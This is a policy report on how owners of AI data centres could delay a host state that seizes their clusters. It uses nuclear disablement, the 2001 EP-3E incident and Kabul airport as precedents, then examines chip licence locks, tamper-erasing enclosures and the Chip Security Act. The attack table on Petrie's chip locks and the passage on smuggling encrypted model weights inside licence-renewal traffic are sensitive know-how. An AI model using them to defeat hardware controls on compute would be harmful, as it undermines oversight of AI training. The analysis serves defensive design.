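A disabled nuclear plant, like a disabled cluster, can restart only when its slowest repair is finished. At Yongbyon, that could have been restoring the fuel supply. Making new rods required rebuilding the fuel plant, which would have taken about a year, while the other repairs at the reactor would have taken months. But North Korea had kept its unused rods, so it could put off rebuilding the fuel plant until the reactor had used them up. As a result, the American teams' removal of furnaces, tanks and lathes from the fuel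 plant did not delay the first restart. It would have caused a long delay if somebody had bought the unused rods first.

The same applies to a cluster whose owner has removed the switch trays but left a room of spares for repairs. The parties to an agreement should first find out which spares the host already has and remove or buy them, and only then decide which part to take out of the racks. This is easier when the spares are declared, as at Yongbyon, where the parties knew what they were negotiating over. Arak is a harder case, because an owner who knows years in advance which part the inspectors will want to destroy can order a second one before they arrive.

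The host might hide spare parts, which is another reason to remove parts such as Nvidia's trays rather than coolant pumps. The host would struggle to stockpile trays unnoticed.

Storing equipment on the owner's soil provides little delay, because the owner can easily take it back out. The main benefit is warning. Hecker pointed out that North Korea could not reverse any of the disabling steps without the American team and the IAEA noticing, and in September 2008 they noticed at once. The other governments had several weeks to react before the reprocessing plant could start, and they used the time to reach a deal. But North Korea also learned that taking a few machines out of storage would bring the United States back to negotiations.

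That kind of warning works only once, because inspectors can't see inside the buildings after they leave. Once they had left Yongbyon in April 2009, North Korea built its centrifuge hall in the middle of a site that foreign governments were watching closely by satellite. Iran let inspectors stay while it installed new cascades, so other governments could follow its work month by month, but they were still slow to act. The United States bombed Natanz and Fordow in June 2025, nearly six years after Iran first broke the limits.

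Seals on crates of network switches stored beside a cluster would work the same way. The host could break them and start installing the switches the same day, so the other parties would get perhaps a few days' notice.

### Differences between a nuclear plant and a cluster

North Korea and Iran owned their plants and had run them or, in the case of Arak, were building them. Yongbyon's own workers had removed the equipment, so they knew how it had been taken apart and where each piece was. The chief engineer who told Hecker in 2010 that he could restart the reactor had been responsible for it for years. A host that seizes a foreign company's cluster may have nobody who has worked on it, which would make restoration slower than the nuclear cases suggest, unless the company had employed local technicians, as most data centres do.

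The two countries could also make many of the parts they needed. North Korea could cast and machine uranium rods, and Iran manufactured its own centrifuges. Hardly any country can produce a modern accelerator, so removing the accelerators would cause a much longer delay than removing furnaces from Yongbyon did.

However, restoring a given number of stored machines should be considerably faster for a cluster than it was at Natanz. Centrifuges spin faster than the speed of sound and have delicate bearings, so some break whenever operators stop, move or restart them. Iran's older model was notorious for this. Chips have no moving parts. Some connectors, fans and pumps will fail after a move, but a host can test each tray, set the bad ones aside and start work with the rest. Data centre crews also don't have to work around radiation, as reactor crews do.

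Neglect also does less damage to chips than to unfinished reactors. North Korea had two larger reactors under construction when it froze its programme in 1994, and after years without work they were beyond saving. In 2010 a Yongbyon official described them to Hecker as ruined concrete and scrap iron, and large cranes were taking one of them apart. A chip that spends eight years in a dry warehouse will probably still run. It will be far behind newer models, but 10²⁴ FLOP is the same amount of computation on an old chip as on a new one.

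Nuclear plants and AI clusters differ most in what happens after a restart. Even with its reprocessing plant working, North Korea needed about four months to extract plutonium from the fuel it had. The restarted reactor was slower still. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *North Korea reactor restart sets back denuclearization*, Hecker expected it to run for two years before unloading its fuel, and to yield 10 to 12 kilograms of plutonium within three years. Other governments therefore had months or years for diplomacy after the restart, whereas a restored site with 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours. If restoring the site took ten days, a training run could be finished on the eleventh.

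## Equipment destroyed before capture: a US spy plane in 2001 and Kabul airport in 2021

The workers who removed equipment at Yongbyon and Natanz had weeks to do it and their own government's consent. The owner of a cluster that the host is seizing would have neither, and might prefer to destroy the hardware. In 2001, the crew of a US Navy surveillance aircraft had about half an hour to try to destroy its equipment before landing at a Chinese air base. American troops trying to do the same at Kabul airport in 2021 had longer, because they controlled the site until their last flight.

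### The EP-3E at Hainan

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea with an American EP-3E, a propeller aircraft that intercepts radio and radar signals. The EP-3E fell about 14,000 feet before the pilot regained full control. He landed on the Chinese island of Hainan 29 minutes after the collision, and the 24 people on board handed over the aircraft about 26 minutes later.

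These times come from the *10th Anniversary Edition EP 3 Damage Assessment*, a secret report finished in July 2001 by the U.S. Navy and the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence. Edward Snowden obtained a copy in 2013. The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) describes the report and gives a longer flight time of about 40 minutes.

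The crew could not use all of that time. They first put on parachutes and began destroying things only when the pilot had enough control to consider landing on water. They stopped when he told them to strap in. One crew member told The Intercept that they had about 20 minutes. The table shows what they did with the main items.

| Item | What the crew did | What China got |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption keys and codebooks | Threw out about 95 percent and tore up the rest by hand | Scraps it could probably piece together |
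| 16 encryption devices | Erased the keys inside | Working devices without keys |
| Three laptops for radar signals | Hit all three with an axe and threw two out | One laptop with its data |
| Portable computer for decoding military data links | Threw it on the floor | All data and software |
| Laptop with signal-analysis tools | Put it away undamaged in the galley | All data and software |
| Communications supervisor's laptop | Hit it with an axe | Perhaps some data |
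| Built-in receivers | Erased memories, smashed screens and controls | Intact tuners and signal processors |

Testers later dropped and stamped on similar computers to find out whether the crew's methods could have worked. None of these tests did enough damage to rule out recovering the data. When China returned the aircraft in pieces, the disks in two of the computers were shattered, but the U.S. Navy and NSA assessors concluded that the crew had not broken them. They believed China had copied the disks and then broken them.

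### Why so much survived

The assessors thought the crew had enough time to throw every sensitive item out of the aircraft, and named poor training as the main cause of the losses. Only one crew member had ever practiced emergency destruction in flight, and eight had never been trained in it. Crews were supposed to train for this after North Korea captured USS Pueblo, an American intelligence ship, in 1968.

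The crew also lacked tools. They had no shredder, and their axe was a blunt hatchet about 16 inches long, meant for cutting a way out of the aircraft. One of them used a metal box of encryption keys as a hammer until it burst open, and the crew lost time gathering up the contents.

Nobody had a complete list of what was on board. The crew had brought nearly a month's worth of future keys and a lot of training material they did not need for the flight. The assessors learned about some of the classified items only when they got the aircraft back. NSA's *Cryptologic Damage Assessment* of the Pueblo also has a section on items missing from the ship's inventory.

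The operators had no order of priority and attacked whatever was within reach. They broke screens, which are easy to replace, and left the sturdier electronics behind them. One person destroyed the pilots' emergency checklists, and another cut the power to a secure radio, which erased its frequencies. The crew could use the radio again after landing only because an officer remembered one frequency. The aircraft carried a written plan with a checklist for each position, but nobody opened it.

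Confusion about where the aircraft would land also hampered the destruction. The wind in the cabin was so loud that many of the crew never heard that the pilot had decided to land at an airfield. The officer in charge of the communications equipment still expected to come down at sea, where the squadron's plan allowed classified material to sink with the aircraft if the water was deep enough, so the computers whose capture would do the most damage stayed on board. The officer who should have overseen the destruction was swinging the axe himself and did not know what was happening in the rest of the cabin.

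After landing, the commander assumed that only scraps remained. He did not ask for a report or order a search, and crew members who knew otherwise did not speak up. The crew spent some of their 26 minutes on the ground tearing up paper while the computers sat in the cabin.

A separate Navy investigation, released with deletions, found no fault with the crew's performance, according to CBS News. The joint assessors called the crew's handling of classified material poor, but they also blamed the organisations that had sent the crew out unprepared. Both the Navy investigation and the joint assessment recommended drills.

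### Erasing keys

The crew's greatest success was erasing the encryption keys, which took little effort and which the U.S. Navy and NSA assessors considered completely effective. NSA designs encryption devices on the assumption that an enemy will eventually capture them, so the secret part is a key that users normally change every day. Within 15 hours of the landing, American authorities had replaced every exposed key except one for GPS, which took 11 days because it had 250,000 users.

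The assessors rated the damage from the lost encryption equipment as low and the damage to tactical eavesdropping as medium. In tactical eavesdropping, the Navy had relied on crews to destroy things in time. The assessors recommended encrypting the laptops' data so that a captured machine would be useless. Overwriting the disks was slower. It took about three hours on the Air Force's RC-135 surveillance aircraft, and the goal was to get that below 30 minutes.

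A cluster's owner could protect model weights in the same way by keeping them encrypted in storage and erasing the key when a seizure begins. Each site should have its own key, so that losing one site would not force the owner to change the keys at all the others. The weights are also in the accelerators' memory while a model is running, so the operators would have to clear that too. These steps would not stop the host from training a new model on the captured chips.

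### Kabul airport

On 30 August 2021 General Frank McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, announced that his troops had disabled 73 aircraft, about 70 armoured trucks and 27 Humvees before leaving Kabul airport. "They'll never be able to be operated by anyone," he said, according to Stars and Stripes (2021), adding that most had already been out of working order. CBS News reports 23 Humvees rather than 27. A later Pentagon report to Congress lists 78 aircraft worth $923 million, all bought for the Afghan government, according to CNN (2022). McKenzie's figure also includes American aircraft, according to The War Zone's *Here’s What The U.S. Military Left Behind At Kabul Airport*, so the two totals may not cover exactly the same aircraft.

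The troops disabled their rocket defence system last. They had used it that Sunday to stop a rocket fired by Islamic State, and McKenzie said they waited until "the very last minute" because the system was slow to take apart and they still needed its protection. AviationPros' *US Military Says Troops Disabled Equipment Before Abandoning it at Kabul Airport* (2021) also reports that they left some fire trucks and forklifts working so that the airport could stay open.

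McKenzie did not explain how the troops had disabled the aircraft. He clearly meant the damage to be permanent, but the Taliban claimed to have repaired about half of the aircraft damaged in the last days. Everstine's *Taliban Trying To Grow Nascent Air Force, Repair Aircraft Left Behind* reports that a US inspector general relayed this claim and said that about 4,300 people from the former Afghan air force had joined the Taliban's. According to Avionews' *Afghanistan* (2023), the Taliban's air force commander claimed in 2023 that more than 70 repairs had been made in two years, but that total may include routine maintenance and aircraft from other bases.

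Outside evidence supports a smaller number. Militarnyi's *The Taliban have managed to restore some of the UH-60A Black Hawks* reports that Lukas Mueller, a researcher, used serial numbers to identify at least seven Black Hawks in Taliban service, including one lost in 2022. He estimated that six to eight were in use in May 2025, out of 36 that the Afghan air force owned at the start of 2021. The true number could be higher, because he can only identify helicopters that somebody has photographed. If even one of these helicopters was among those the Americans disabled at Kabul, the claim that the disabled aircraft would never fly again is wrong, but this evidence does not confirm that half of them do.

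The loss of maintenance may have grounded as many aircraft as the deliberate damage did. The share of Black Hawks ready to fly fell from 77 to 39 percent in June 2021, as foreign contractors were leaving, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog*. The Pentagon's inspector general expected the captured equipment to have a limited life without those contractors, The Washington Times (2022) reports. A host state would get more use from a cluster that soon wears out than from helicopters that do, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can finish within hours, while an air force needs its helicopters for years.

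Moving aircraft abroad worked better than breaking them. Air University notes that many Afghan pilots kept their aircraft out of Taliban hands by flying to neighbouring countries as the government fell. Elsewhere in Afghanistan, the Taliban captured a great deal of undamaged equipment. John Sopko, the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, counted 40,000 vehicles left in the country, about 400 times the number that troops disabled at the airport. "Some of [the equipment] was destroyed, a lot of it wasn't," he said in an article on a George Washington University website, and he blamed the Pentagon's poor system for tracking weapons.

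### Repair by swapping parts

Damage that would ruin a single machine may do little to a fleet. A mechanic with ten broken helicopters can take parts from some to repair the others, without having to find spare parts elsewhere.

Suppose each machine needs two kinds of part, A and B, and someone destroys half of each kind at random. A machine survives intact only if both its parts do, which happens a quarter of the time. But half of the A parts and half of the B parts are still good, and by pairing them up a mechanic can get half of the machines working. In general, if a share s of every kind of part survives and each machine needs k kinds:

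share of machines still intact = sᵏ

share working after swapping = s

Adding more kinds of part makes the damage look much worse without making the fleet any harder to restore. (In a small fleet, luck will leave one kind scarcer than the rest, and the mechanic will restore slightly fewer machines.)

A hurried crew might break one part in every machine, choosing whatever is easiest to reach. No machine would then start. But if each machine needs ten kinds of part and the crew's choices are random, nine-tenths of every kind survive, and the mechanic can restore nine machines in ten by swapping parts between them. If the crew breaks the same part in every machine, it needs just as many blows, but no machine can be restored until spares arrive.

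| Kinds of part per machine | Half of all parts destroyed: intact | Half of all parts destroyed: after swapping | One random part broken per machine: after swapping | Same part broken in every machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 5 | 3% | 50% | 80% | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 50% | 90% | 0 |

Aircraft are harder to restore by swapping parts because the parts fit only the same type. Defense Daily's *Demilitarization of 73 Aircraft in Kabul May Have Involved 8 Types* suggests an average of about nine aircraft per type. If each of nine aircraft had ten kinds of part and one had been broken at random, a mechanic could usually restore six or seven of the aircraft. The Taliban's claim to have restored about half would be plausible if the troops had damaged different parts in different aircraft, but nobody has published enough detail to test this. Aircraft that were already out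 of order would also have helped, since a helicopter grounded by a bad engine can still supply rotor blades.

### How many accelerators have to be destroyed

Parts are easy to salvage from a large cluster. The example site has about 12,500 identical servers in one building. If staff broke one in ten components, chosen at random, in every server, the host could combine the working parts into about 11,250 servers. Their 90,000 accelerators could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in under eight hours, compared with seven for the undamaged site, although rebuilding the servers would take longer than the training.

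The staff should therefore break the accelerators in every server, since they are the only part the host cannot replace. The next table shows the training time on the accelerators that still work, at 40 percent utilisation. It excludes the time the host needs to find and reconnect them.

| Share of accelerators destroyed | Accelerators left | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
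| None | 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 50% | 50,000 | 14 hours | 58 days |
| 90% | 10,000 | 69 hours | 289 days |
| 99% | 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 99.9% | 100 | 289 days | 79 years |

To hold the smaller run back for a month, a destruction system has to work on more than 99 chips in every 100.

Destroying other parts would add little. A host left with one percent of the accelerators needs only one percent of the switches and power supplies, and it can buy substitutes for many of those. A second target is useful mainly in case the attack on the accelerators fails.

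The pattern of failures also affects how soon the host can start using the chips. If one percent of the chips survive at random, technicians have to test all 12,500 servers to find them, which would take fifty people about five working days at 10 minutes per server. If the disabling system fails completely in one of four halls, perhaps because of a broken control line, the host gets 25,000 chips that are already connected and can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours. A separate trigger in each rack would avoid this but would add many more devices that could go off by accident.

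Spare accelerators can defeat a disabling system even if it works perfectly. If the owner keeps two percent extra in a storeroom for repairs, the host has 2,000 working chips after every rack is disabled, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks. The inventory therefore has to cover the storeroom, the loading dock and the repair bench, as well as faulty servers waiting for repair, since most of their accelerators may still work.

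### The time needed and the order of work

People with hand tools could not destroy a cluster in the time the EP-3E crew had. If 20 technicians needed five minutes per server, they would finish about 116 servers in 29 minutes, which is less than one percent of the site. The whole site would take them 52 hours. A system meant to disable a cluster during a sudden seizure therefore has to be built in beforehand and act on many machines at once.

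Even then, the host might interrupt the destruction. Suppose the system destroys accelerators at a steady rate and needs an hour to destroy them all. If soldiers cut its power after 54 minutes, 10,000 chips survive, and the host can finish the smaller run in three days. Most of the delay comes from the last few minutes of destruction, so planners should compare the time needed to destroy every chip with the shortest warning they expect.

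The owner can use the earlier minutes better by doing the quick steps first. The owner should start by erasing the key to the stored weights, because this takes seconds and nobody can retrieve copies once the host has made them. If the chips have a reversible lock, the owner should close it next. The lock could hold the host back during the slower, permanent destruction, and it would give the owner a last chance to stop if the alarm proves false. RC-135 crews also work in two stages, destroying material they no longer need for the mission first and leaving the rest until capture looks likely.

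Staff should disable the systems they need to control and report the work only at the end, as troops did with the rocket defence at Kabul. At a cluster, these would include the management network, the link to the owner's headquarters, and the doors and fire alarms for as long as people are inside.

### Who may give the order

The EP-3E's commander was a fairly junior officer on his first deployment in that role, and he had no instructions for a landing in China. He had a working radio on the ground but did not ask for guidance. About two dozen Chinese military personnel, several armed, stood around the aircraft, and he shut down the engines because he thought the personnel were growing impatient. The squadron's plan gave him final responsibility for destroying equipment but ranked this below his crew's safety.

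A data centre manager would be in a weaker position. The manager might be a citizen of the host state, with family nearby, and could face prison for destroying property the government had just claimed. The owner should expect some managers to refuse and others to wait for confirmation they never receive.

The owner could keep the decision at its own headquarters, but then the order has to travel over a link that the host can cut. It could instead authorize staff in advance to act once contact is lost, or install a system that acts automatically, though an ordinary network failure could also trigger that system. Giving more people authority makes it more likely that someone gives the order in time. On the RC-135, any of three people can start the process. That suits an aircraft with a few racks of electronics better than a site worth billions of dollars, where an owner might want two people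 to approve any permanent step but let one person activate a reversible lock.

### Confirming the result from outside

Other states need to know how many accelerators survived to decide how quickly to act, but appearance is an unreliable way to judge this. The broken disks that China obtained from the spy plane looked destroyed, and the helicopters at Kabul looked unusable to the general who had ordered them disabled.

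Satellites and power readings could show whether the whole site was running again, but they would probably not reveal a small number of surviving accelerators. xAI planned 150 megawatts for 100,000 accelerators. At that rate, 1,000 accelerators need about 1.5 megawatts, roughly what a large office building draws, and the host could move them to another town.

The best evidence that the chips were disabled would have to leave the site before the host cuts the link. On the Army's RC-7 surveillance aircraft, each operator finishes a checklist and reports to a supervisor, who tells the pilots. A cluster could send similar reports automatically if the owner held a list of every accelerator's serial number and each rack sent a signed message as its chips failed. Outsiders could then count every chip without a message as usable. If they had received messages for 99,000 of the 100,000 chips, they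 would assume that the host had 1,000 usable chips and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP about 29 days after getting them to work together.

A message shows only that the system detected a failure, and a chip that stops responding may have a burnt-out power connection that a technician can repair. The Navy did its tests after it had lost the aircraft, but the owner of a cluster would have to test the method beforehand on old accelerators and let independent engineers try to revive them.

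## AI chips that stop working without permission

A lock inside every chip could stop a whole cluster far faster than staff with hand tools, and would leave the hardware intact. Each chip would run only while its owner or another authority kept renewing its permission, and the authority could resume renewals after a false alarm. Plan A's "continue" messages are such permissions.

### How an operating licence works

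An operating licence is a digital permission that lets a chip run for a limited time or do a limited amount of work. It depends on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The authority signs each licence with a private key, and the chip holds a public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes this cycle:

1. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the authority.
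2. The authority signs a licence for that number and sends it back.
3. The chip checks the signature and the number.
4. If both are right, the chip adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
5. Every operation uses up some of the allowance, and the chip stops when it reaches zero.

Old licences can't be reused, because each one matches only a random number that the chip has already used. Taking the chip apart doesn't help anyone forge a new licence, because it contains only the public key.

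Petrie's allowance is measured in operations rather than days, so a host can't extend it by tampering with a clock. It also starts at zero whenever the chip powers up. A host that cuts the power during the seizure, or moves the chips to another building, loses whatever allowance was left.

A lapsed licence could slow the chip instead of stopping it. Cutting every chip to one percent of its speed would lengthen training as much as destroying 99 of every 100 chips, but the owner could reverse the slowdown.

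### How long a licence should last

A host that keeps the power on can use whatever allowance is left. The worst case is a seizure just after a renewal. The table shows how much the example site of 100,000 H100s could then compute at 40 percent utilisation.

| Computing time per licence | FLOP available after the seizure | What the host could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2.4 × 10²² | 2 percent of a 10²⁴ run |
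| 1 hour | 1.4 × 10²³ | 14 percent of a 10²⁴ run |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Three 10²⁴ runs |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | One run the size of GPT-4's |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | One 10²⁶ run |

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection. For emergencies, he proposes satellite links or carrying the licences to the site on storage devices. Licences of that length make sense against smugglers, who need chips for months, but a host state could pass MIRI's limit three times over in one day of licensed use. To prevent this, licences would have to last only about an hour. Any longer outage would then stop the site, so the owner would need several independent connections.

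The allowance could also build up, because only work reduces it. A chip that receives a licence every day but sits idle for a week ends the week with seven days' worth. An operator helping the host could arrange this before the seizure. Petrie's description includes no upper limit on the allowance, but a designer could presumably add one.

Frequent renewals also create a risk of leaks, which Petrie notes may worry owners of data centres without outside connections. Petrie estimates that a chip has to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers for each renewal. For 100,000 chips, that is a gigabyte per renewal, or 24 gigabytes a day with hourly licences. Random numbers look like encrypted data, so a spy who could replace them with pieces of an encrypted model might smuggle out a one-terabyte model in about six weeks. Inspectors would have to make sure that the numbers came from the chips'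 own generators.

### Thousands of locks in each chip

In an earlier design, Petrie put the licence check in firmware and used security hardware that chips already contain. He considers this the fastest way to introduce licences, but warns that a skilled attacker with physical access could defeat the check by attacking a single point.

Petrie's 2025 design instead spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each one generates its own random number, checks its own licence and keeps its own allowance. It also performs a simple task the chip needs, such as adding numbers or deciding whether a packet of data goes left or right. A block whose allowance runs out stops doing its task, and the chip's results become wrong. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual situation in computer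 security, where an attacker needs to succeed only once.

Petrie estimates that each block would need about 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. He based the estimate on other engineers' published circuits and did not build or simulate a block. He acknowledges that placing thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's layout.

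The next table lists the main attacks he considers.

| Attack | Petrie's defence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbing the chip's power or circuits so that it skips a check | The attacker has to fool thousands of blocks that check at different times | Nobody has tested this on a real chip |
| Editing the circuits | Each chip needs thousands of edits, at a scale too fine for most tools | A state may have better tools |
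| Using only circuits that have no block | Auditors check that every route through the chip passes several blocks | The audit has to find every route |
| Exploiting a design flaw | Several types of block by independent designers | One flaw opens every block of the same type |
| Changing the design before manufacture | Auditors take sample chips apart | The sample may miss altered chips |
| Stealing the signing key | Several parties have to sign, and each batch of chips has its own key | A thief with enough keys can unlock every chip in the batch |
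| Destroying the signing key | Backup copies in several countries | If all copies are lost, the chips never run again |

Petrie designed his scheme mainly to resist a secret project with about a billion dollars and no government backing. He treats a state that openly attacks chips in its possession as the "ambitious" case, and a host state that seizes a cluster fits that case. It may employ people who have designed such chips, and it may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

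The lock is also meant to prevent a host from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. A host that unlocked only 1,000 could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, so the lock could meet this goal without preventing a run of that size.

The possible delay ranges from hours to years. If a host has to edit 5,000 blocks per chip, and each edit takes 10 minutes and never ruins the chip, one machine would need five weeks per chip, and 50 machines would need nearly two years for 1,000 chips. But if the host finds a flaw it can exploit with software, it could unlock the whole site in an afternoon. Planners cannot tell beforehand which will happen, but they can reduce the risk by paying independent teams to attack the chips for several years before relying on them.

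Using several types of block also helps, because the host has to defeat them all. Petrie sketches one type that uses no cryptography, in case someone breaks the mathematics behind the signatures. The block and the authority share 10,000 secret bits. For each licence, the block picks 50 of them at random and the authority has to supply their values. An eavesdropper who recorded about 100 licences over five years would know half the bits, but would still have to guess about 25 of the next 50. Petrie estimates that this would take about a year with a one-second wait per guess.

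To make the secret last, these blocks would need a new licence only once a month. A month would be far too long by itself against a host state, but the other blocks would stop the chip within the hour. The monthly blocks would matter only if the host had already broken the others.

### Enclosures that erase keys

Makers of security equipment have long protected secrets from people who have physical possession of the machine. Banks keep their most important cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, which are small computers inside an enclosure with sensors. The stricter levels of FIPS 140, the US certification standard for these devices, require the module to erase its keys when someone opens it. Petrie recommends keeping the licence-signing keys in such modules.

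Erasing a key does no physical damage, and an owner with a backup can reload it. An accelerator without keys would still be a working machine, like the encryption devices on the EP-3E. The enclosure therefore delays a host only if the chip cannot run without the erased key.

Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple have proposed combining the two under the name "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". A separate processor would monitor the accelerator's work and enforce rules the parties had agreed on, and a secure enclosure would protect both. If the enclosure detected tampering, it could either erase the keys that the processor needs, which the owner could reverse, or permanently disable the accelerator.

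An enclosure around an accelerator would be much harder to build than one around a bank's keys, because it has to let in coolant and up to 1,800 watts of power without leaving a gap for tools. Parts of a large cluster fail several times an hour, so technicians would constantly need to open enclosures, and each opening would need authorisation or would erase the keys. The owner could instead replace sealed units whole and repair them in another country, but this would require more spares, which would also need locks.

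### Electronics that destroy themselves

DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme in 2013 on electronics that disappear on command, so that an enemy could not recover sensors left on a battlefield. For this programme, PARC, a research company owned by Xerox, demonstrated a small chip in 2015 that shattered into tiny fragments when it received a signal.

An accelerator would only have to be damaged beyond repair, so something less drastic than making it disappear might be enough. But a demonstration on one small chip provides little evidence about whether a system would work on more than 99 percent of a cluster's accelerators after years of heat and vibration. Testing is also difficult, because every realistic test destroys a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

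Some permanent measures would leave the circuits intact. For example, a chip could record in write-once memory that it must never run again. The owner couldn't undo this, but a host that bypassed the check could still use the chip, since the rest of it would work. The measure would then have delayed the host no longer than an ordinary lock, and the owner would have given up the ability to restore the chips.

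| Measure | Maturity | Can the owner reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence check in firmware | Published design that uses existing security hardware | Yes, with a new licence |
| Embedded security blocks | Design on paper | Yes, while the signing keys exist |
| Enclosure that erases keys | In commercial use for small security devices | Yes, with a backup key |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Proposal | Depends on the tamper response |
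| Self-destroying electronics | Laboratory demonstrations on small chips | No |

### Three triggers

A lock or destruction system can respond to an outside command, the loss of a regular signal, or tampering that it detects. A host state controls the power, communications and building, each of which affects these triggers differently.

| Trigger | If the host cuts communications | If the host controls the power | If the host controls the building |
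|---|---|---|---|
| Command from outside | The command never arrives | Chips that are off can't receive it | The host can also block radio signals |
| Lapse of a regular signal | The chips stop when their allowance runs out | Cutting the power stops them sooner | The host can attack the lock for as long as it likes |
| Detected tampering | No effect | The sensors need stored energy of their own | The host can use the machines without opening them |

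Petrie rejects shutdown commands sent from outside because they can't reliably reach chips that are offline, shielded or in an unknown place. If a cluster is at a known address, the owner might get a command through in the first seconds of a seizure, and the chips would stop at once instead of using up their last hour of allowance. But the host chooses when the seizure starts, so it can cut the cables first.

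Letting licences lapse works better because the host can't prevent it by isolating the site, but somebody has to stop signing new ones. If a server at the owner's headquarters signs every request automatically, a host that takes over quietly and leaves the network running will keep getting licences. The authority could avoid this by signing only after inspectors on site have confirmed, by a method the host can't imitate, that they are still in control. The host might then try to force the inspectors to cooperate, so they would need a way to signal duress.

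This arrangement also speeds up detection. When inspectors stop reporting, the authority knows within one renewal period that something is wrong, though it may take longer to rule out a network fault.

Tamper detection is most useful for protecting another lock, because it would not stop a host that used the machines without tampering with them. If the chips stop when their licences lapse and the host opens the enclosures to get at the lock, the sensors can erase the keys. A host with a few spare units could practise on those first, which is another reason to keep track of spares.

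The choice of who signs the licences also matters. Under Plan A, the owner's rival signs them, so it could keep the chips running if it captured them. Petrie's design allows for several signers. If every licence needed both an American and a Chinese signature, neither government could run captured chips alone. But either could shut down the other's economy by refusing to sign during an unrelated quarrel, or by accident if it lost its key.

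### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Supporters of off-switches in chips argue that governments will not always be able to guard data centres. Petrie accepts that controlling data centres directly is the simplest method, but says that commercial and strategic pressures put chips in places with little oversight. He also thinks the danger from AI could change quickly. If a developer discovered that a common training method produced power-seeking systems able to design biological weapons, governments would want a way to stop chips already in use.

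Smuggling gives the argument some support. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips* (2026) describes a US criminal case in which prosecutors say that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that about $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks. They also allege that the smugglers used replica servers to fool inspectors. No court had ruled on these claims. If they are true, inspectors who monitor stored trays or racks will have to test the hardware as well as count it.

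Nvidia rejects built-in off-switches altogether. China's internet regulator accused it of putting kill switches and tracking functions in its accelerators, and heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* connects the accusation with the H20, a model made for the Chinese market. Nvidia responded in August 2025 with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denies that its chips contain any of these and calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia argues that good security uses many layers so that no single flaw can bring down a system, and that a kill switch deliberately creates such a flaw.

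Nvidia's main example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but let the government keep a copy of the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users did not trust it. Nvidia also rejects the comparison with remotely erasing a phone, because the phone's owner controls that function. The company compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

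Petrie's design answers part of this objection. Its thousands of independent blocks leave no single point of failure for someone trying to unlock the chips to exploit. But the blocks still depend on the signing keys. A hacker who destroyed every copy of the keys could permanently disable each chip that needed them, perhaps including chips in hospitals and air traffic control, which Nvidia lists among the uses of its products. Using separate keys for each site or locking only the chips in large AI clusters would limit the damage.

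The comparison with the car dealer fits an exported chip better than it fits a cluster that a company owns abroad. An American company that installed locks in its own data centre in the Gulf and kept the keys would be more like the driver. The host state would know about the lock from the contract, but it might refuse the site on those terms, especially if its own ministries or companies would depend on the computing power.

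In *'Kill switch'*, an opinion column in an Indian newspaper, Sharma (2026) warns that export rules could require a chipmaker to switch off processors in a country's defence systems during a conflict. He says there is no widely documented case in which Nvidia, AMD or Intel has acknowledged remotely disabling customers' chips over an export violation. He still expects that the next chips on the world market may contain a kill switch without customers knowing, but offers no evidence.

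### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has been debating a milder measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters of advanced AI chips to show that the chips have not gone to countries such as China. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법* (2026). By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, although The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the final defence bill with few changes, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Both chambers still had to pass that bill, but they have passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

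The Act does not require a disabling function. The version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The amendment also does not direct the department to require location checks that need hardware changes. Exporters could comply without changing the chips, since regular on-site audits count as a security mechanism.

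The Chip Security Act does not ban kill switches, although CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, claims that it "explicitly forbids" them. The relevant clause only rules out reading the Act as an order to require them. Another clause preserves the department's existing powers under export law, and nothing prevents a company from adding a lock voluntarily. The group's position still shows that some of the strongest supporters of chip tracking oppose remote disabling.

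Congress seems to have moved away from the idea. An earlier text of the bill, on the website of the House Select Committee on China, called for a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. Huizenga's version omits this but calls for studies of other ways to prevent unauthorised use. The first study would be due two years after the Act became law, and the department could require improved mechanisms up to two years after such a study.

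Even if the Act works as intended, it would do little about a seizure. One of its approved methods measures how quickly a chip replies to a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. But if a host seized a cluster and ran it in place, the chips would still be at the address on the export licence and would pass every location check.

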